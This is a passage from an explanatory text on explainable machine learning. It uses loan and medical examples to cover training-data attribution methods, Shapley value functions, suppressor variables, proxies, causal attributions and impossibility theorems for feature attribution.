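Suppose a third bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Its model groups people by whether they have a low income and whether they have missed a payment, and each group's predicted risk is the share of its past borrowers who defaulted. The applicant has a low income and a missed payment, as did ten past borrowers. Six of those ten defaulted, so her predicted risk is 60%. If the bank deletes one of the six defaulters and retrains the model, her risk falls by 4.4 points to 5/9, or 55.6%. If it instead deletes one of the four who repaid, her risk rises by 6.7 points to 6/9, or 66.7%. Deleting any one of the other 990 borrowers does not change her predicted risk.

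Retraining this model takes one division, but a large model needs a whole training run for each removed example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a small language model's training set of 1,024. Repeating everything with 50 random seeds to reduce noise brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining for every example.

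### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique that statisticians had developed decades earlier for small datasets. It works out how the model would shift if one record counted very slightly less, then scales the answer up to a full removal. The estimated change in the output f for applicant x when the bank removes record z is

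(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of records. The gradients here are with respect to the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

The last factor, ∇L(z), measures how the loss on record z changes with the parameters, and it is large when the model predicts that record badly. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how steeply the average training loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse converts ∇L(z) into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the average loss rises slowly. ∇f(x) then converts that change into a change in the model's output for this applicant.

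In the third bank's model, her prediction depends on only one parameter, her group's risk estimate of 0.6. If the loss is half the squared error, the pull of a defaulter is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Only 10 of the 1,000 records affect this parameter, so H is 0.01 and its inverse is 100. The output is the parameter itself, so ∇f(x) is 1. The estimated effect of removing one defaulter is therefore (1/1,000) × 1 × 100 × (−0.4) = −0.04, a fall of 4 percentage points, compared with a true fall of 4.4. Removing someone who repaid gives an estimated rise of 6 points, compared with a true rise of 6.7. If her group had 500 members and the same default rate, the inverse would be 2, and removing one defaulter would lower her risk by only 0.08 points.

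For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating H⁻¹∇f(x) once for each applicant and reusing the result for every training record. A harder problem is that the formula assumes training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks rarely do. The usual remedy adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but this changes what the formula estimates.

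### Following the training run

A neural network learns in many small steps, each using a few examples. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits each training example with the change in loss on the case being explained during the steps that used that example. If a step that used one past defaulter's record cut that loss from 0.50 to 0.47, TracIn credits that example with 0.03 for the step. In the ideal version, where each step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in loss over training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes TracIn as Integrated Gradients for training examples.

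Tracking every step is impractical, so the working version uses k saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′),

where ℓ is the loss, wᵢ the parameters at checkpoint i, ηᵢ the step size, z the training example and z′ the case to explain. The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that improves the model on z also improves it on z′. Examples with positive totals are *proponents*, and those with negative totals are *opponents*. TracIn needs no Hessian, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

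TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out. If the bank's records include two nearly identical defaulters, deleting one may not change the prediction, because the model learns the same thing from the other. Leave-one-out then gives both a score near zero, even though deleting both might turn a refusal into an approval. Garima and colleagues consider this a defect of leave-one-out, and TracIn avoids it by scoring each example on the training steps that used it.

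### Learning from many models

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) retrained an image classifier 300,000 times, each time on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. For each test photograph, they then fitted a linear function that predicts a new model's output from the list of training photographs that model had seen. The function's coefficient for each training photograph is that photograph's attribution. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training all 300,000 would take one processor about 59 days, even though the classifiers were far smaller than models in commercial use.

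TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), is a substitute for datamodels that needs less computation. It replaces the network with a linear approximation that takes each example's gradient as input. A gradient can have millions of entries, so TRAK shortens it by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how the gradients relate to one another. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for simple linear classifiers, averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

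Most of these methods have a counterpart among feature attributions:

| What the method does | For inputs | For training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one item and compares the outputs | replacing one input | leave-one-out |
| Averages over all orders of joining | Shapley value | Shapley value of each example |
| Fits a linear function to many altered versions | LIME | datamodels |
| Adds up changes along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn |

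*Interpreting AI Systems Through Features, Data, and Model Components* (Zhang, 2025) treats feature attribution and data attribution as versions of one problem. A third version, component attribution, measures how much each internal part of a model contributes. Data attribution, like feature attribution, depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst can leave out a training example without picking a replacement value for it, but must still decide which other examples to keep. Leave-one-out keeps them all. Datamodels keep about half, so one of two near-copies is often present without the other and can be credited with an effect on the prediction.

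### Similar cases

A bank could instead show the applicant the past borrowers who most resemble her. This is easy to compute and understand, but it does not measure how much each borrower contributed to her score. All ten past borrowers in her group match her on both inputs, so a similarity ranking ranks them equally. Yet removing any one of six would lower her predicted risk, and removing any one of the other four would raise it by more. If the ranking also used facts that the model ignores, such as her postcode, it could put people at the top who had no effect on her score.

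Koh and Liang found that, in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7. This effect could not be detected from the similarity between the images. In another of their models, photographs of dogs were among the training images that most helped it recognise a fish. Park and colleagues also tested similarity inside the network, comparing the numbers it computes for each image. The training examples picked this way often looked convincing, but the similarity scores could not predict the effects of retraining.

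### Checks against retraining

To check an estimate of how training examples affect a prediction, researchers can remove the examples, retrain the model, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Koh and Liang found that the two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples for one test image. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and later work found the method much less reliable on larger networks.

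Park and colleagues proposed the *linear datamodeling score*, now a common test of attribution methods. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged their outputs. They then predicted the output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 means that the method ranked all 100 halves in the right order. Influence functions and TracIn did significantly worse than TRAK on this test.

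*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best results so far. It computes the influence of each example exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared predicted with actual losses. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

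Part of that gap may arise because the methods predict different things. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Earlier methods predict what retraining would do on average. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice and predict what would have happened to one particular model, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know. Suppose two training runs on the same records put her risk at 9% and 11%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. The difference between her approval and her refusal then comes from the random choices in training, rather than from any past borrower's record.

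*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods should predict the whole spread of outcomes over training runs. In one small example, removing a data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that tracks only the average would rank that point as unimportant.

### Language models

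By 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter language model, using approximations to the Hessian. A high score is hard to check at that scale, because nobody can retrain such a model for every query. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on much smaller models. They trained two models, removing from one's training data every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive like "himself". They then took test sentences that only the model trained with those sentences got right and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

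With the best method for each property, the share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives. It was at most 35% for facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. A standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words scored 100% on reflexives, but did worse than influence functions on most other properties. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also describes conflicting results, with word search ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others.

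Errors only partly explain the low figures for facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, for example Paris without France. These sentences may still have contributed to the prediction, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. But a reader looking for the source of a fact will often find a sentence that doesn't state it.

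The near-perfect figure from *MAGIC* is for random subsets of fine-tuning data, which leaves open whether the method works as well for individual sentences from the much larger initial training. Sindlinger and colleagues left the method out because it scales poorly to many queries. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing a language model's data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead design a language model from the start so that people can trace its outputs.

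### "Applicants like you defaulted"

Suppose the attribution is exactly right, and the third bank tells the applicant that people like her defaulted, when six of ten did and four repaid. The bank could show her only the six defaulters' files, and everything it showed her would be true. She needs to see the opponents (the four who repaid) as well as the proponents (the six who defaulted) to know how close the balance was.

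The records may also be wrong. A recorded default might be a disputed bill or a clerical error, and attribution does not distinguish it from a correct record. Attribution can still help developers find such errors, because a wrongly labelled example tends to have an unusually strong influence on the model's prediction for that same example. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by this self-influence. The first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. A developer can check the images in such a list and correct their labels, but an applicant looking for errors would need access to other people's files and some way of knowing what really happened to those people.

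Even if the records are correct, the ten past borrowers may not be the right comparison. Suppose she has held one job for ten years, as four of them had, and only one of those four defaulted. The default rate among borrowers who also resemble her in this way is 25%, not 60%. Neither figure is reliable with so few cases, and the attribution can't show which comparison is better, because it reflects only what the model learned from the inputs it had. Even if 60% is the right figure for people like her, four in ten of them would repay, and she may be one of them. Whether the bank may judge her by what other people did is a separate moral question.

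Tracing a prediction to training examples can show how few of them it depends on. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, less than 0.4% of the total, was enough to make the model's answer wrong. Koh and Liang trained a model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. To test whether their method could detect a distorted training set, they deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had.

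The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The coefficients did not show why, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger ones than the input for being a child. For one wrongly classified child, influence functions identified the four remaining children, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. A developer would know from that list that the model had learned about children from four cases. If a parent were told only that most of the children in the records had returned to hospital, that would be true of the records, but the parent could not know that 20 other children had been left out.

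## Association in the data, use by the model, and cause in the world

When a bank tells an applicant that her low income contributed to her refusal, it may be making any of three claims. The first is that past borrowers with low incomes defaulted more often than others (association). The second is that the model's output depends on income, so changing the income entered would change some people's scores (use). The third is that low income makes people default, so more of them would repay if they earned more (cause).

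A feature can be associated with an outcome in the data, used by the model, or a cause of the outcome, and each of these can be true without the others. Suppose the bank's records include the number of letters each borrower received from a debt collector. Borrowers who defaulted received more letters, so a model that has this number will use it. But the defaults caused the letters, so stopping the letters would not get anyone's loan repaid. If the bank deletes the column and retrains the model, the number of letters is still associated with default, but the model no longer uses it.

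The claims also need different evidence. A bank can check an association by comparing default rates in its records, without a model. It can check whether the model uses an input by changing that input and seeing how the output changes, which is the idea behind LIME, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients. To show that income affects repayment, it would need an experiment, such as a wage subsidy for randomly chosen borrowers, or assumptions about what causes what. Sarpong and Commey consider mistaking attributions for causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

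### Two ways to fill a gap

Shapley values can support a claim about the model's use of an input, or about a mixture of use and association, depending on how the software fills in missing inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses income alone, refusing applicants with a low income (output 1) and approving everyone else (output 0). The bank's files also contain a flag for applicants who live in certain postcodes. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have the postcode flag, and 90% have both or neither. An applicant with both asks why the bank refused her.

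The *interventional* value function fills each gap with values from the whole reference population, regardless of what is already known about the applicant:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where x_S stands for her values on the inputs in S, and X_R for random values of the remaining inputs. Statisticians call this a marginal expectation. The *observational* value function draws only on people who share her known values, which makes it a conditional expectation:

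v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

For this applicant, the two versions differ only when the postcode is known and the income is missing. The interventional version draws incomes from all applicants, half of whom have a low one, so v(postcode) = 0.5. The observational version draws them from people in the flagged postcodes, 90% of whom have a low income, so v(postcode) = 0.9.

| Value function | v(∅) | v(income) | v(postcode) | v(both) | Score for income | Score for postcode |
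|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the second row, income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if second, averaging 0.3. The postcode adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if second, averaging 0.2. Two-fifths of the credit therefore goes to the postcode, which the model does not use, so reversing the postcode flag in every file would not change any of the bank's decisions.

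If the two flags always agreed, each would get 0.25. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with this result to argue against the observational version. A bank that reports SHAP values may have used either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but this is hard to compute, so their KernelSHAP software approximates it with the marginal one.

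### Which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the output, and a programmer can change one without changing the others, even if no such change could happen in a person's life. On this view, the only causal knowledge needed is that a model's inputs cause its output. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

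The word "interventional" therefore refers to changing the entries in a file. A score of 0.5 for income doesn't imply that a pay rise would leave the applicant's other circumstances unchanged or make her more likely to repay.

The main objection to this version is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. A lender's model might similarly use income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. For an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000, the ratio can only be 25%, but the interventional version combines her income and debt with other people's ratios, such as 80%. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output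 for it may be arbitrary, but that output still affects her scores. A dishonest lender could also exploit this to manipulate the scores.

In the postcode case, suppose the two flags always agree. One model refuses people with low incomes, and another refuses only people with both flags, so they make the same decision about every real applicant. For someone with both flags, the interventional version gives income 0.5 and the postcode 0 under the first model, but 0.25 each under the second. The observational version gives 0.25 each under both. A critic can object that the interventional scores differ only because they take into account applicants with just one flag, who don't exist. A defender can reply that the models really are different, and that this will matter as soon as someone with a low income moves to another postcode.

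The observational version requires an estimate of how every set of inputs relates to the rest, which the model does not contain. Its scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists, even when the model stays the same. If the analyst lists only income, income gets 0.5. Adding the postcode flag lowers this to 0.3, and adding a branch code that exactly duplicates the flag lowers it to 0.23, with 0.13 each for the flag and the code. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could therefore reach different figures for a sensitive characteristic. They call the choice between the value functions a catch-22 and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning.

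Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of score. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their population averages, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

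That result was almost inevitable, because for that kind of linear model, an input's interventional score equals the change in the output when the input is set to its average. The result confirms that the scores describe what the model uses, but it doesn't show that applicants could make those changes or that the changes would help them repay.

Their other test, which had a scientific purpose, used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one input from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because observational scores also credit genes that the model doesn't use. This can help a biologist choose which genes to test next. But observational scores credit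 correlated genes whether or not those genes affect the response, so an experiment is still needed to find out which ones do.

The observational version may not be necessary even for this purpose. The researchers also tried an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated inputs, and found that interventional scores then recovered more of the right genes than they had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours. For the applicant who asks why the model refused her, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version, which at least doesn't attribute the refusal to a postcode that the model ignored.

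### Using an input that predicts nothing

A model can also use an input that has no association with the outcome. Suppose a signal determines the outcome. Input A is that signal plus an unrelated disturbance, and input B is the disturbance alone. The model computes A − B, which cancels the disturbance and leaves the signal. If a person's signal is 1 and disturbance is 2, then A = 3, B = 2 and the output is 1.

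Suppose both inputs average zero across the population. In a linear model, an input's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so A scores 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 and B scores −1 × (2 − 0) = −2. B alone does not predict the outcome, because the disturbance is unrelated to the signal. It helps only by showing how much of A to disregard. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. Someone who sees the −2 may well conclude, wrongly, that a high B is evidence against the outcome.

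The observational version doesn't remove the problem. If the signal and the disturbance follow independent bell curves of equal width, the best guess from A = 3 alone is that half of it is signal, so v(A) = 1.5. B alone gives v(B) = 0, and both together give 1. The scores are then 1.25 for A and −0.25 for B. B's score is closer to zero than before, but it isn't zero, because knowing B corrects the guess made from A alone.

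Stefan Haufe and co-authors used examples like this in 2014 to show that even the coefficients of a linear model can mislead. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version. A blood marker reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

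To find out how common the problem is, Wilming and colleagues generated images of two classes and knew exactly which pixels differed between them. Other pixels, the suppressors, contained only a disturbance, which the classifier could use to cancel the same disturbance in informative pixels. They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied methods including LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and permutation-based importance. Most of the methods failed to distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

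Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a score is meant to show. The experiment counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome, and by that standard a suppressor should score zero. But the classifier does use the suppressor pixels, so a zero would misdescribe it. The researchers' stronger point is that readers routinely assume that a highlighted brain region, for example, is related to the disease the model predicts. The scores don't justify that inference, even when the model is linear and accurate and the software has no errors.

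Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with exact formulas for a problem with two inputs. One input contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise, which has correlation c with the noise in the first. Whenever c is not zero, the best possible classifier uses the second input, and gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all give it some importance. In one setting, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, permutation importance, measured as added squared error, is 1.91 for the informative input and 0.51 for the suppressor.

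One method in their comparison, the *pattern* method that Haufe and co-authors proposed, gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. In the example above, B is unrelated to the output A − B, so its score is zero. But the method would give a positive score to the postcode flag that the bank's model never uses, because the flag is more common among people with low incomes. Its scores therefore support only claims about association.

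*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer score of this kind, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of an input's movement is in the same direction as the model's output, and 0.5 means no consistent direction. In the postcode case, income would score 1 and the postcode flag, which the model does not read, would score 0.9. Someone who took these scores as measures of use would think that the model relied on both inputs almost equally.

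### Proxies for protected characteristics

A suppressor such as the patient's sex can make attributions suggest a link that doesn't exist. Attributions can also hide a real link. A lender that isn't allowed to use ethnicity can leave it out of the model, but another input may act as a *proxy*, standing in for ethnicity because the two are correlated.

Suppose a model refuses everyone from the flagged postcodes and approves everyone else. Half of the applicants belong to a particular ethnic group, and 90% of that group live in flagged postcodes, compared with 10% of the other applicants. The bank therefore refuses the two groups at those rates. For a refused member of the ethnic group, the interventional scores are 0.5 for the postcode and 0 for ethnicity. The zero is correct because the model has no access to ethnicity, but it does not show that ethnicity makes no difference to who gets a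 loan.

The observational version gives 0.3 to the postcode and 0.2 to ethnicity, so it at least reveals a connection. For this reason, some researchers consider it an advantage to give credit to inputs the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of refusing services to whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case in which a proxy matters. Chen and colleagues also think observational scores can help detect bias, though they note that an analyst can find proxies by checking correlations directly. Comparing the refusal rates of 90% and 10% is even simpler.

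However, a positive observational score does not show that the lender has discriminated. The calculation uses only how often the characteristics occur together, so any characteristic that matched the postcode flag equally well would also get 0.2, whether it was ethnicity, renting a home or owning a dog.

The dispute over the Apple Card shows that an attribution may not reveal why two groups receive different outcomes. Cickovic and Serafino discuss the case in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on *Bank Underground*, a blog by Bank of England staff. In 2019, they recall, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. They say attribution methods struggle to explain this outcome. New York's financial regulator investigated and in 2021 reported finding no unlawful discrimination. Attributions for one woman's limit would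 not have listed gender, whether the gap came from a proxy for gender, from real differences in credit history, or from comparing people who were less alike than they seemed.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that the difficulty is one of principle. They call a set of explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get similar explanations regardless of their protected characteristics. Whether this holds depends on what would happen if the characteristic were different. Someone's ethnicity may affect where she can live and what she earns, and records alone are not enough to distinguish those effects from correlations. They conclude that explanation methods that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify its fairness without causal assumptions.

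### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers have therefore built causal assumptions into the scores. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace the value function with

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The *do* operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, represents setting the inputs in S to the applicant's values in the real world and letting any effects on other inputs follow. An input that the model never uses can then receive credit, but only if it affects one that the model does use.

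For the model that reads only low income, the scores depend on why income and postcode go together. Heskes and colleagues compare four possibilities, and all four are compatible with exactly the same records:

| Why income and postcode agree | v(postcode) | Score for income | Score for postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low incomes move to the flagged postcodes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Living in a flagged postcode lowers people's incomes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
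| Something else, such as parents' wealth, affects both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first row, moving an applicant to a flagged postcode wouldn't change her income, so half of the possible incomes would still be low. In the second, the move would change her income. The bank can't tell which row is correct by collecting more records of the same kind, because the rows differ only in what would happen if somebody intervened.

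The method requires the analyst to supply a partial causal order, such as "season comes before weather", rather than a complete causal diagram. The analyst must also judge whether inputs on the same level are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers also assume that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. If the order is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and the data may not reveal the error.

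They tried the method on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ordinary interventional scores explain both days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores also give credit to the season, because it affects the temperature, so they differ between the two days.

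An alternative, *asymmetric Shapley values*, averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If living in a flagged postcode lowers incomes, the postcode always joins first and gets 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for income. This suits people who want to trace a result back to its root cause, but the scores can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is on. When the output is 1, each input gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, even though neither affects the other, the scores become 0 and 0.5.

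Both kinds of score still explain the model's prediction. If the model overestimates how much income matters for repayment, its causal Shapley values will contain the same overestimate. These values describe how facts in the world affect the prediction, which can differ from how those facts affect repayment.

### Learning effects from simulated data

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, ask about the outcome itself. For each input in a table of data, they want to estimate

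τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y,

where Y is the outcome and σ_Y its standard deviation. They rescale the inputs so that +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the average. For income, τ measures how much average repayment would differ if everyone had a high income instead of a low one.

The researchers trained a neural network to estimate such effects, using simulated tables from 11 families of causal models. Because they wrote the simulations, they could calculate the true effects and train the network to predict them from the table alone. Given a new table, the network estimates an effect for every column at once, and the user doesn't have to supply a causal diagram.

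On new simulated tables, the correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO's estimates and from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP scores, depending on the type of table. SHAP's lower correlation is unsurprising because it was built to explain a model's predictions, not to estimate effects in the world. The difference is clearest when one cause works through another. If job training raises income and income raises repayment, adding training data to a model that already uses income improves its predictions little. Training then gets a low SHAP score, even though offering it to more people could substantially raise repayment.

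FADO still relies on the causal assumptions built into its simulations. It did worst on tables with linear relationships and bell-shaped noise, where several causal explanations fit the data equally well. It then averages over those explanations, weighting each by how common it was in training. FADO also did less well when the simulations contained hidden causes. A rival method called do-Shapley did better in those cases, but it has to be given the true causal model.

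Tests with real data are more mixed. One test used inputs from a real study, a simulated outcome, and extra columns known to have no effect on that outcome. FADO's estimates were almost zero for columns of pure noise, but averaged as high as 0.53 for proxies that were correlated with a real cause. Ordinary regression gave 0.01 for the same proxies because it also had the real causes available.

Another test used a marketing experiment in which a retailer sent an e-mail to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data as an extra column. Changing that copy could not make anyone visit the site, yet FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the effect of the e-mail, the only column the retailer had assigned at random, at −0.01, which was too low. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO identifies which inputs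 are causes but does not reliably measure the size of their effects. The e-mail test also casts doubt on whether FADO can identify causes.

The results were better across 124 randomised trials without added columns, where FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a method designed for this task, reached 0.96.

Even a perfect version of FADO would give one number per column for a whole population. Two banks with the same records would get the same numbers, even if only one bank's model used income. A bank could also run FADO before it had a model. The result might help the bank decide whether to use income in a lending rule, but the bank could not use it to explain to an applicant why the model refused her.

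## How far an attribution can be relied on

Even a correct attribution may not show how changing an input would change the output. An applicant who is told that her income added 0.2 to her risk score will probably conclude that earning more would lower the score, but it may not. A complete method divides the difference between her score and the average score among the model's inputs. If income is the only input, it gets the whole difference, regardless of whether a higher income would lower her score.

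Three hypothetical banks use models whose only input is income. Each bank has equal numbers of applicants at five income levels, and each model gives an applicant who earns $30,000 a risk of 0.7.

| Bank | Risk at $20,000 | Risk at $30,000 | Risk at $40,000 | Risk at $50,000 | Risk at $60,000 | Average risk | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
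| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Banks A and B both give her income a score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. After a pay rise to $40,000, her predicted risk would fall to 0.5 at bank A but rise to 0.9 at bank B, perhaps because past borrowers on that income took out larger loans. Bank C's model is identical to bank A's for incomes up to $40,000, yet her income gets a score of zero there because her risk equals the average. She might think her income made no difference to bank C, although the same pay rise would cut her risk there by 0.2.

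### Inferring what the model does nearby

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. They imagine an analyst who sees only the attribution and must choose between two claims about the model near one case, such as "risk falls as income rises" and "risk rises as income rises". She may use any rule, including a randomized one.

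Two numbers measure how good her rule is. *Specificity* is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true, for whichever model gives her the most trouble. *Sensitivity* is the same worst-case probability for the second claim. The theorem is that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always accepting the first claim gives 1 + 0 = 1, so reading the attribution can't guarantee a better result than ignoring it.

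Banks A and B show how the proof works. Their attributions are the same, so the analyst accepts "risk rises" with the same probability p for both. She is right about bank A with probability 1 − p and about bank B with probability p, and these sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for every case, every input and every pair of claims. They can construct a model with any given behaviour near the case and any given attribution score by changing the function far from the case until the average gives that score.

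The theorem holds under two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and the reference population includes values outside the range the analyst is asking about. Second, the family of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The analyst can therefore calculate a linear model's slope by dividing the score by the applicant's distance from the average.

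SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which is the slope at the applicant's position and gives the right answer for small enough changes. This reverses the usual ranking of the methods, since researchers developed SHAP and Integrated Gradients partly to overcome the gradient's weaknesses.

The mistaken inference also occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to assess eligibility rules. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bank C shows why this does not follow. The conclusion about a particular rule may still be right, but the researchers would have to check it another way, such as by dropping the rule and recalculating the ratio.

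### Worst cases and typical models

One can object that the theorem concerns the worst possible model. Banks do not design their models to confuse analysts, and training might favour functions whose attributions are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues first calculate how often an attribution differs in sign from the model's slope when the model is chosen at random. They use functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the two signs at x = 1. Suppose n is 2, the values in the reference population average 0, and their squares average 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Across all the settings they consider, the signs disagree between 25%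 and 50% of the time.

They also tested real networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit applications, and three of them collections of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. They could then check whether an analyst could have learned from the attributions which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

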